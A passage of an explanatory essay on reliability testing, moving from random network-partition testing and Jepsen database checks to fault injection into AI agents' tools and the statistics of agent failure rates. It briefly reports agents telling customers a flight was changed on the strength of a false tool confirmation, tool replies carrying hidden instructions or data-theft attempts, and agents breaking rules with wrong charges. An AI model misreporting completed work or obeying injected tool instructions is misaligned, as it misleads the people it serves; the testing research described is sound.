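A 95% chance of separating every pair of machines takes eight random partitions for five machines and 17 for 100. With 100 machines, there are 4,950 pairs, each of which stays together in all 17 partitions with a probability of at most 1 in 131,072, so the chance that any pair is never separated is below 4%. By the paper's general formula, putting every three of the 100 machines into three different groups takes 76 random three-way partitions.

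A careful design needs even fewer partitions. If the tester numbers 100 machines in binary and makes one partition for each digit, with the machines that have a 0 in that position on one side and those that have a 1 on the other, seven partitions separate every pair at least once. But random partitions are easy to generate, and the tester can combine them with random operations.

Finding a bug can also depend on which operations the test runs, as with one in the data store etcd. In an older version, a machine answered reads from its own copy by default, even if a partition had cut it off from the majority. Majumdar and Niksic consider five machines, a random split into two and three, and then two random operations. Each operation is a read, a write of 0 or a write of 1, sent to any of the five machines, so there are 15 possible operations. The bug appears if the first operation writes a new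 value to one of the three connected machines and the second reads from one of the other two. This happens in 6 of the 225 possible pairs, or 2.7%, so 61 attempts have about an 80% chance of finding the bug at least once.

The theorem guarantees that the tests meet the goals, but not that the goals include every dangerous fault or that the tester recognises an error. For example, one bug in the search engine Elasticsearch involved a machine that could still reach both sides of a partition, and these goals don't cover that case.

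Random schedules also waste effort if a system has to reach a certain state before anything interesting can happen. *Model-Guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a random scheduler may spend most of a run reordering votes while the machines try to elect a leader, and process few user requests. The paper's tool tracks each run in a simplified model of the protocol. If a run reaches a new state in that model, the tool makes variants of the run by swapping two messages or changing which machines crash. AFL similarly makes variants of inputs that reach new branches of the code. The tool found 12 previously unknown bugs in two implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps replicas in agreement, and four of them appeared only with this guidance.

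### A Jepsen test

Since 2013, Jepsen has examined more than two dozen databases, queues and similar systems. A typical test has five steps:

1. Start the system on several machines.
2. Have several clients send random reads and writes at the same time.
3. Meanwhile, let a separate process, the nemesis, partition the network or pause and kill parts of the system, and later undo the damage.
4. Record when each operation started and ended and what it returned. This record is the history.
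5. Check whether some legal order of the operations could explain the history.

Because the tests run on real machines and a real network, rerunning one doesn't reproduce a failure exactly, whereas rerunning a simulation with the same seed does. But the tester can examine other people's software without rewriting it.

Which orders are legal depends on what the system promises. One of the strongest promises is linearizability. A history is linearizable if each operation could have taken effect at a single instant between its start and its end, with the results that a single copy of the data would have given in that order. Suppose the database stores the amount refunded for an order, which is €0 at first, and four clients use it:

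| Client | Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes €40 | 0 ms | 10 ms |
| B | Reads €0 | 2 ms | 5 ms |
| C | Reads €40 | 4 ms | 8 ms |
| D | Reads €0 | 12 ms | 14 ms |

The first three operations fit together if B's read took effect at 3 ms, the write at 6 ms and C's read at 7 ms. D's read doesn't fit anywhere, because it started after the write had ended and should have returned €40. It would be wrong even if it had started at 9 ms, with the write still in progress, because C's read had already returned the new amount.

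Checking a long history can be very slow because the checker may have to try many orders. Ten overlapping operations have about 3.6 million possible orders, and 20 have 2.4 × 10^18. Operations that don't overlap have a fixed order, which leaves fewer orders to try. But an operation that times out overlaps with every later operation, since the database may still carry it out at any time.

In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) used a faster kind of check on a replicated database whose makers advertise "no lost transactions". A transaction is a group of operations that the database should treat as a unit. Every write in his test added a new number to a list, so a read of the list showed which writes had come before and in what order. A checker called Elle used these reads to work out which transactions must have preceded which others, then looked for cycles.

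In one such cycle, a transaction found list 468 empty and added a 3, while another added a 6. Later reads showed the 6 before the 3. No legal order is possible, because the transaction that added the 3 must have come before the other to find the list empty, but after it for the 3 to follow the 6. If two clerks updated a refund total this way, one of their changes could disappear.

Kingsbury tested clusters of three machines and reported four problems, all still unresolved when he published in March 2026:

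- When all the machines crashed at nearly the same time, the database lost writes that it had already confirmed. The main cause was a setting that MariaDB's documentation recommended, under which the database confirms a write before storing it safely on disk.
- With a safer setting, a combination of crashes and partitions still caused such losses once every few hours of testing. In one run, the database lost about 19 seconds of writes to four lists.
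- Cycles like the one in list 468 occurred even without any faults.
- Every few minutes, also without faults, a transaction failed to see a write that the database had already confirmed, just as client D did.

Many clients working at once were therefore enough to expose half of the problems without injected faults. The checker can be wrong too. In October 2026, Jepsen released a fix for a major safety bug in another of Elle's tests.

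### Faults in a live service

Chaos engineering injects faults into a service while real customers are using it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a collection of programs that deliberately caused failures in the company's own systems. The shop's engineers might predict that refunds completed per minute will stay the same if one of the three replicas goes down. They would then shut one down at a quiet time, watch the refund rate, and restore the replica at once if the rate fell.

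This kind of experiment can reveal problems that don't exist on a test cluster, such as a wrong time-out setting on the live servers or an alarm that reaches nobody. But its oracle is coarse. If the database paid one customer in 10,000 twice, the number of refunds per minute would still look normal. Jepsen's history would show the double payment if it occurred during a test.

### Giving an agent faulty tools

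An agent depends on tools that can time out, refuse requests or return bad data. A tester can simulate these failures by putting a small program between the agent and its tools that changes some replies and passes on the rest. Few developers do this. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests cover requirements such as security, speed and resilience, and most of those cover security.

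Gupta tested agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. In one experiment, the test program injected one kind of fault at a time into between 15% and 20% of tool calls. The agents completed 98.75% of tasks when calls timed out, 97.5% when replies were incomplete, and 93.75% when tools refused calls because there had been too many. Gupta concludes that refused calls do the most harm, partly because agents give up instead of waiting and trying again. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by four runs, which could easily be chance.

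Silent faults appear to be a much bigger problem than visible ones. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record a run with working tools, then run the agent again with the recorded replies and change exactly one of them. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios:

| Kind of fault | Examples | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails visibly | Time-out, error, refused permission, renamed fields | 92% |
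| The tool returns bad data | Outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty reply | 47.5% |
| The tool is hostile | Hidden instructions, false claims, attempts to steal data | 92% |

In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure, 1.21 billion, along with the year. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

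The remedies differ as well. With automatic retries, the weakest agent passed all ten time-out scenarios instead of three. Retries hardly helped with outdated data, since a tool with an old record will probably return it again. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and say readers should treat the results as a hypothesis. Real tools might return outdated data less often, or with clearer signs that something is wrong.

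A tool can also report success when it has done nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected this fault into the airline tasks of *τ-bench*. When the agent tried to change a reservation, the tool confirmed the change but left the reservation as it was. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

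An agent sees the unchanged reservation only if it looks the reservation up again. In 57 of the 101 runs, the agent never saw this evidence that the confirmation was false, and in another 27 it saw the evidence only after relying on the confirmation. The agent relied on the confirmation despite having seen that it was false in only 17 runs, so a tester would be wrong to conclude that agents ignore contrary evidence 72% of the time.

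The agents behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, but still relied on the false confirmation in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw it in 30 runs and relied on the confirmation every time. He and colleagues also repeated some runs without an interface cue that had encouraged agents to read the reservation again, and reliance on the false confirmation rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

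Fault injection works well for databases but is more complicated with agents. A network partition determines which messages each machine in a database can receive. If a tester gives an agent a false confirmation, however, the agent may or may not discover that it is false, depending on what it does next. To find out what went wrong, the tester therefore has to read the trajectory and note what the agent had seen at each point.

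### Bad decisions with working tools

Faulty tools can expose many errors in the refund agent. It might pay twice after a time-out, invent a delivery date when it can't look up the order, give up when a tool returns a message to wait, or promise the customer money that the bank never sent. In each case, the agent fails to cope with something that went wrong outside the model.

The customer with the broken parcel can receive the wrong refund even when every tool works. The agent doesn't search for her earlier report, so it pays her half. Injected time-outs don't help testers find this mistake, because it doesn't depend on them. Without injected faults, the simpler of Gupta's two designs completed only 87.5% of the travel tasks, and his agents sometimes closed support tickets that they should have passed on to a more senior team.

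Fault-injection studies can even filter out such mistakes. He et al. injected a fault into a task only if the agent had first solved it with working tools. This is a sensible way to measure the fault's effect, but it excludes tasks the agent fails even without the fault.

Random testing of databases also benefits from the small number of things that can go wrong in the environment: machines crash, and networks delay, lose or reorder messages. Majumdar and Niksic's theorem would also apply to an agent's decisions if a tester could list the m situations that matter and show that a random test produces each one with probability at least p. Nobody has such a list for all the ways a customer might describe a broken parcel. It is also unclear whether an agent's mistakes depend on as few conditions as a shallow bug does.

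## How repeated runs are turned into a failure rate

The estimate that a random scheduler might need 12,000 runs to find a depth-2 bug comes from a calculation that works for any system with a fixed chance of failure in each run. It suits probabilistic programs especially well because their programmers choose the random draws and one run doesn't affect the next.

Suppose the shop's software picks one refund in a hundred at random for a human to audit, and crashes whenever it does so. Each test run has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. The probability that 100 runs all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a programmer who sees 100 runs without a crash can't safely assume the fault is absent.

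### How many clean runs are enough

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this below a chosen error ε, the tester needs

(1 − p)^n < ε, which means n > ln ε / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the number of clean runs n needed to rule out a failure rate of p is roughly ln(1/ε) / p, where ε is the accepted chance of error. With ε at 5%, n is about 3/p, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

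*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) describes an extension that adds this calculation to pytest, a popular Python testing tool. The programmer writes an ordinary test and chooses p and ε. The extension works out n and repeats the test until it fails once or has passed n times. It gets n from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many draws it takes to see every one of several outcomes. With two outcomes, pass and fail, and a small p, this gives the same n as the formula above.

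One example is a random walk that starts at 0 and takes 20 steps, each up or down by one with equal probability. A run fails if the walk ends at 10 or higher. If the requirements allow at most 1% of runs to fail, the tester needs 390 runs to ensure that a system with a higher failure rate has at most a 2% chance of passing them all. Detecting a failure rate of 1 in 1,024 with the same 2% chance of missing it takes 4,004 runs.

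Christensen and colleagues chose 1/1,024, or (1/2)^10, as the walk's chance of ending at 10 or higher, but the exact chance is about 2.1% because the walk can get there in many ways. Guessing too low a failure rate does little harm here, since the extension stops at the first failure, which comes after 48 runs on average. Guessing too high is worse, because if the tester plans for a rate of 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 68% chance that all 390 runs pass.

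If the true violation rate is at least p, all n runs pass with probability below ε. This guarantee limits how often the test would miss such a fault. Christensen and colleagues also write that after n clean runs "the property holds with probability" 1 − ε, which doesn't follow from the guarantee.

The probability that a program is correct after passing depends on how common faults were beforehand, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose a company runs each of 1,000 programs 390 times. Ten of them never produce a violation, and the other 990 have a 1% chance of one on each run. About 20 of the faulty programs show no violation and pass, as do all ten good ones, so two-thirds of the programs that pass are faulty. If only ten of the 1,000 programs were faulty, there would be an 82% chance that none of those ten passed.

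The formula also holds only if p is the same in every run. That is a reasonable assumption for the audit, because the code fixes the probability. A replicated database has no fixed probability unless the tester controls the schedule, and an agent's failure rate may change when its provider updates the model.

### When some failures are acceptable

One failure is enough to reject a program that should never crash. But a shop that uses a refund agent usually has to accept some failures, so it needs to say how many and what counts as one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They would count a correct refund as a failure if the agent took an unauthorised action to issue it, and would count handing an unclear case to a human as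 a success. They also point out that incident reports often don't say how much the system was used. Ten complaints about the refund agent would be a failure rate of 10% if it had handled 100 conversations, but 0.01% if it had handled 100,000.

Suppose the shop requires the agent to handle at least 85% of damaged-parcel complaints correctly. Engineers used to flaky tests might run one such conversation and allow two more tries if it fails. The software engineer t0yv0 (2025) calculates the effect of such retries in *evals are not flaky tests*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes at least one of three tries 99.9% of the time. If a new prompt lowers its success rate to 50%, it still passes 87.5% of the time, which is above the required 85%. Retrying makes sense when the variation comes from an unreliable outside service, but here the shop wants to measure the agent's own variation.

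A better test counts the successes in n runs and computes a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. *AgentAssay* compares this interval with the required rate and gives one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval lies at or above the requirement, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". With a requirement of 85%, this gives:

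| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% | Fail |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. This makes very small tests hard to interpret. Andrew Donheiser's test, for example, sends each request eight times and requires the agent to use the right tools in at least 85% of the runs. An agent that succeeds in seven of the eight runs passes, but the 95% interval for its success rate is 53% to 98%. An agent with a true success rate of only 60% would get at least seven successes about 11% of the time. The test can still catch an agent that has stopped working altogether, which may be all that a developer wants from a quick check.

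### What it costs to notice a decline

Developers often want to know whether a change has made the agent worse. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the shop wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall. If it knows the old rate exactly, the standard formula is

n = ((1.645 · √(0.9 · 0.1) + 1.282 · √(0.8 · 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 102

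The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 90%. The two square roots measure how much single results vary at each success rate, and 0.1 is the drop in success rate that the test should detect.

If the shop has to measure the old version too, that measurement has its own error. The number of runs for each version is then

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · (0.9 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 215

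The total is 430 runs instead of 102. *AgentAssay* estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 430 runs would cost about $2,000 to $6,500 for one kind of conversation. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 750 runs of each version.

The shop may have thousands of old conversations in its logs, which would give the old success rate almost exactly and bring the number of runs needed back towards 102. But this works only if the test conversations resemble the logged ones. If a larger share of the test conversations are about broken parcels, the success rate could fall even though the new version is no worse.

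Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. With 50 kinds of conversation and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 92%. *AgentAssay* therefore uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next smallest with 5%/49 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but detecting a real decline takes more runs.

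Recording more than success or failure can reduce the number of runs needed. *AgentAssay* summarises each trajectory as a list of numbers describing features such as the tools used, and tests whether these lists have changed between versions. In its experiments, this detected 86% of changes where comparing success rates detected none. However, a change in behaviour is not necessarily for the worse. If the refund agent starts looking up the order twice, the numbers change even if every customer still gets the right refund.

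### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A tester who has planned 102 runs learns little from the last 90 if the agent fails the first 12. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it suffices. For the refund agent, the test keeps a score that shows how much better a success rate of 80% explains the results than a rate of 90%:

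1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After a success, multiply the score by 0.8/0.9. After a failure, multiply it by 0.2/0.1, which doubles it.
3. If the score reaches 18, conclude that the rate has fallen. If it drops to 0.105, conclude that it hasn't. Otherwise, run the agent again.

The accepted error rates set the two limits, 18 (0.9/0.05) and 0.105 (0.1/0.95). Five failures in a row are enough to report a decline, but passing takes 20 successes in a row. One failure counts as much as almost six successes because a failure is twice as likely at an 80% success rate as at 90%, while a success is only slightly less likely.

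By Wald's formulas, this test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. That is roughly half of the 102 runs in the fixed plan, with about the same chances of error. *AgentAssay* gives averages of 52 and 34 for these two cases, but its own formula gives about 54 for the second case too.

The test saves runs on average, but not every time. If the true rate is around 85%, the evidence favours neither side, so the test takes about 80 runs on average and sometimes far more. A team with a limited budget can set a maximum number of runs and report "inconclusive" if the score is still between the limits at that point. It can then pay for more runs or keep the old version.

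A tester can't get the same benefit by computing an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stopping when it looks good. Each check gives a lucky streak another chance to produce the desired verdict, which raises the error rate well above 5%. Wald's limits account for these repeated checks.

### At least one success, or all of them

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, but pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") help to show this. For one task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. A benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks.

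To estimate them, a tester runs every task m times, where m is at least k, and counts the successes c for each task. The estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They give the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success, or only successes. If the refund agent handles the broken parcel correctly in seven of ten runs, there are 120 possible groups of three. Only one group consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 groups all three runs succeed, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

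Estimating pass^3 by cubing the observed success rate (0.7³, or 34%) overestimates it on average. With one run per task, for example, each task's observed rate is either 0 or 1. Cubing changes neither value, so the estimate of pass^3 would always equal the ordinary success rate.

Two agents might both succeed in half of their runs. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the others, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run.

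| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

Agent B may be more useful for writing software if good tests can pick out the correct attempt among eight. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt, and a wrong refund may be hard to take back. The shop could find out which complaints agent A can't handle and send those to a human, but it couldn't do this with agent B because every complaint is equally risky.

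But Agent A's higher pass^8 means only that if it has served a customer well once, it would serve them well again on the same task. It isn't more likely than the other agent to serve eight different customers correctly. If each customer brings a random task, both agents get all eight right with a probability of 0.5^8, or 0.4%.

### More runs or more tasks

The difference between the two agents also determines how a tester should spend a limited number of runs. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, picked at random from the work that the agent will do, with m runs of each. The variance of its average score is

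(V_tasks + V_runs / m) / N

V_tasks is the variance across tasks of p, the probability of success on a task. V_runs is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and measures the variation between runs of the same task. For agent A, V_tasks is 0.25 and V_runs is 0, and for agent B the values are swapped.

With 100 tasks and one run each, both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Running every task ten times reduces this to 1.6 points for agent B but doesn't help for agent A, whose score depends only on which tasks the tester picked. If enough tasks are available, 1,000 tasks with one run each are better than 100 tasks with ten, because the larger N reduces both parts of the variance. If the tester instead wants to know whether a new version does better on the same 100 tasks, V_tasks no longer matters, and repeated runs are the way to reduce the error.

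Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents vary between runs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral. The harnesses were a minimal one of their own and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it.

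For each combination, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks. Published improvements of two or three points are often based on one run of each version. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by three points or more about one time in six. Detecting a true improvement of two points would take about ten full runs of each version, with the same error chances as in the refund example.

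Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym still solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks, depending on the run. None of the six standard deviations fell, and some rose, but ten runs are too few to show that the increases are real. With the minimal harness, DeepSWE's solve rate fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's stayed at about 64%. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore be measuring a different configuration from the one people will use.

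DeepSWE with R2E-Gym falls between agents A and B. It solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With the same average, an agent like A would score 34.4% on all three measures, and one like B would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The standard deviation between DeepSWE's runs was 1.5 points, while an agent like B would have 2.1, so roughly half of the variance in DeepSWE's results comes from differences between tasks.

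These variations are small compared with the effect of the harness. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with the minimal harness and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Repeating either experiment would make its average more precise but would not show how much the result depends on the harness.

### Whether newer models are more consistent

The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested were well behind the best ones even when the study appeared in February 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because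 an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature 0 or, for reasoning models, at the provider's default settings.

They calculate 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much success remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rephrases the instructions |
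| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide how dangerous an agent is if it behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

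They conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

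The newer models' stated confidence was better calibrated on both benchmarks. On GAIA, however, they were no better than earlier models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the latest were worse. This matters because an agent that says it is 90% sure after every conversation, and is right in 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which conversations a human should check.

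The low consistency of outcomes depends partly on how the researchers define it. If p̂ is the fraction of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is

(2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would call that progress. Pass^5 doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when an agent's chance of success on a task rises. Five runs are also few for this measure. Agent B should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five coin tosses can't split evenly.

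GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the study, looks much more consistent in *cua-speedrun*, where only two of the 50 desktop tasks had mixed results over five attempts. The formula above gives it an outcome consistency of 0.97, and its pass^5 is 84%. *cua-speedrun* uses desktop tasks and its own harness, so its results aren't directly comparable with GAIA's and don't measure the improvement since GPT-5.5. They do show that low consistency isn't inevitable for agents.

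The newest models still make occasional mistakes on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all the variants correctly across repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. The stricter scores ranged from below 20% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the highest score to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released that same month.

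The stricter score combines both kinds of variation. A model loses a family if it answers the same question differently on different attempts, or if it always misses one variant. The variants of a question tend to be easy or hard together, so 544 questions carry less information than 544 unrelated ones would. The researchers allow for this in their confidence intervals by drawing whole families at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the score changes, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A tester who writes four versions of each refund complaint should likewise resample whole complaints, treating each complaint rather than each version as an independent unit.

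The 85.8% isn't a success rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in at least one of four tries. Misreading pictures accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a refund agent that reads only text might make fewer mistakes of this kind. It could also have many chances to make mistakes with tools or in long conversations, which the exam doesn't include.

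## What a sample can say about a very large decision space

An agent's decision space contains every sequence of choices it could make across the situations it could meet. A common argument against relying on tests is that this space is too large to sample, and Burden (2024) gives a careful version of it in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. People can freely combine the tasks they give a general AI system (his example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin), so the tasks vary along many dimensions. The number of tests needed to maintain the same coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten values per dimension, three dimensions give 1,000 combinations and 12 give a trillion.

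This is true of coverage. But a tester who only wants to know how often an agent fails doesn't need to cover the space.

### How often the agent fails on average

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on conversations drawn at random from the ones its customers really have. The distribution of situations that a system meets in real use is called its operational profile. Let p be the agent's true failure rate under this profile, and p̂ the share of failures in n independent runs. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

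P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the tester sets ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The number of possible conversations doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,400 runs are enough whether there are a million or 10^40. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. *AgentAssay* estimates that complex tasks cost $5 to $15 per run, so the test would cost about $90,000 to $280,000. A company that serves millions of people can afford that, though it is expensive for a shop.

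The result is an average, though, so it can hide rare failures. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about a parcel delivered to a customer who has died, and the agent always handles it badly. There is an 83% chance that none of the 18,400 runs includes such a case. These conversations also add only a thousandth of a percentage point to the failure rate, so the shop could know its average very well and still not know that the problem exists.

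### How many paths there are

A long task allows too many sequences of decisions to test them all. Huo and colleagues note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue. If an agent had ten options at each of 40 steps, there would be 10^40 possible sequences. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe to try them all.

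The number of possible sequences is a poor measure of how varied an agent's behaviour is, because the agent doesn't choose evenly among its options. If it picks its most likely option 99% of the time at each of 40 steps, 67% of its runs follow a single sequence. If it does so 90% of the time, only 1.5% do, although the number of possible sequences is the same.

Researchers were counting the paths an agent could take well before agents ran on language models. Winikoff and Cranefield studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014). Programmers write a library of plans for these agents. Each plan serves a goal and has a condition that determines when the agent can use it. A plan consists of actions and smaller goals, which have their own plans. If a plan fails, the agent tries another one for the same goal.

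Consider the goal of sending a customer €40, with two plans: pay by card or pay by bank transfer. Each is a single action that can succeed or fail. Without second tries there are four paths, two of which succeed. With second tries there are six:

- One payment method works at once (two paths).
- One fails and the other then works (two paths).
- Both fail, in either order (two paths).

The difference is small here, but it grows with each level of sub-goals. A goal with two plans, each with three actions of its own and two sub-goals like this one, has 1,024 successful paths, compared with eight if the agent never tries again. With one more level, the agent still has only 62 actions but has 6.3 trillion successful paths, compared with 128 if it never tries again.

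Winikoff and Cranefield asked how many tests it would take to cover every path, and concluded that testing a whole BDI system isn't feasible. They checked that this wasn't just a result of their neat artificial examples by looking at a business-process agent at Daimler with 57 goals. It had between about 10^12 and 3 × 10^20 successful paths, depending on how many actions they assumed for each of the lowest-level plans.

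Covering every path is an extremely demanding standard, however. By the same count, an ordinary program of 62 statements without loops can have up to 7 billion paths, and programmers test such programs all the time. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017), one of the two researchers repeated the analysis for branch coverage. The numbers became manageable:

| Actions in the agent | Successful paths without second tries | Successful paths with second tries | Tests for branch coverage |
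|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 128 | 6.3 × 10^12 | 141 |
| 363 | 1.6 million | 1.0 × 10^107 | 6,391 |
| 627 | 10.5 billion | 3.1 × 10^184 | 10,777 |
| 776 | 1.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^157 | 1,585 |

Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimum but still sees a case for covering paths, since an agent's history can affect what happens next. For example, an agent may treat a slow card payment to a customer as failed and then pay by bank transfer, so the customer is paid twice. Testing each branch by itself wouldn't reveal this fault, because it occurs only when the transfer follows the card payment.

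The 2014 paper also contains a result that weakens the link between size and risk. In the agent with 363 actions, suppose that each action fails 5% of the time. Without second tries, the agent fails to reach its main goal 72% of the time. With them, it fails 0.8% of the time, although the number of paths has grown from millions to more than 10^107. A larger space can therefore belong to a more reliable agent. (Reaching the goal isn't the same as behaving correctly. Winikoff and Cranefield mention a traffic agent that reaches its goal by turning every light at a junction green.)

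A language-model agent is harder to test than a BDI agent in that nobody has written down its plans. There are therefore no branches to count and no equivalent of the 141 tests, except for the code around the model. When a payment fails, the agent may retry, apologise, look for another tool or do something its developers never considered.

### Are agent failures shallow?

A concurrent program with four threads and 1,000 steps has about 10^602 schedules, but a random scheduler needs only around 12,000 runs to find a bug that depends on two ordering constraints. If agents' failures depended on equally few conditions, the size of the 10^40-sequence space would matter much less.

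There is some evidence that they do. In Mazumder and Lia's experiments with faulty tools, replacing a single tool reply with outdated or contradictory data made agents fail about half of the scenarios. In Huo and colleagues' example, an agent misreads an instruction in the first of its 40 steps, and that mistake alone spoils the run, whatever the other 39 steps are. GPT-6 Astra failed six desktop tasks in all five attempts, so those failures evidently didn't need a rare sequence of random draws.

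Other evidence suggests that some agent failures depend on more than a few events. Huo and colleagues also report that even the best language models have difficulty maintaining the quality of their reasoning over very long contexts. If an agent stops applying the refund policy because 60,000 words of conversation have accumulated, no two or three events would explain the failure. Failures with simple causes may also be overrepresented among the examples, because they are easier to diagnose and publish. The same bias affects the studies of how many factors cause ordinary software failures.

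A failure that depends on only a few conditions can still be very hard to trigger. The scheduler's guarantee relies on each condition being fairly likely. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it reads three particular words in a row. If a tester generates 50-word messages at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the phrase appears in about one message in 20 billion. Customers don't write random words, so a common phrase would appear in their messages much sooner, though an odd one might never appear.

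It is therefore an open question how shallow agents' failures are. To measure depth, a researcher needs a list of the events that could matter. A scheduler has such a list because it controls the threads' steps. For an agent, the list would have to include wording, tone, earlier messages and the contents of every document the agent reads.

### One failure in a million

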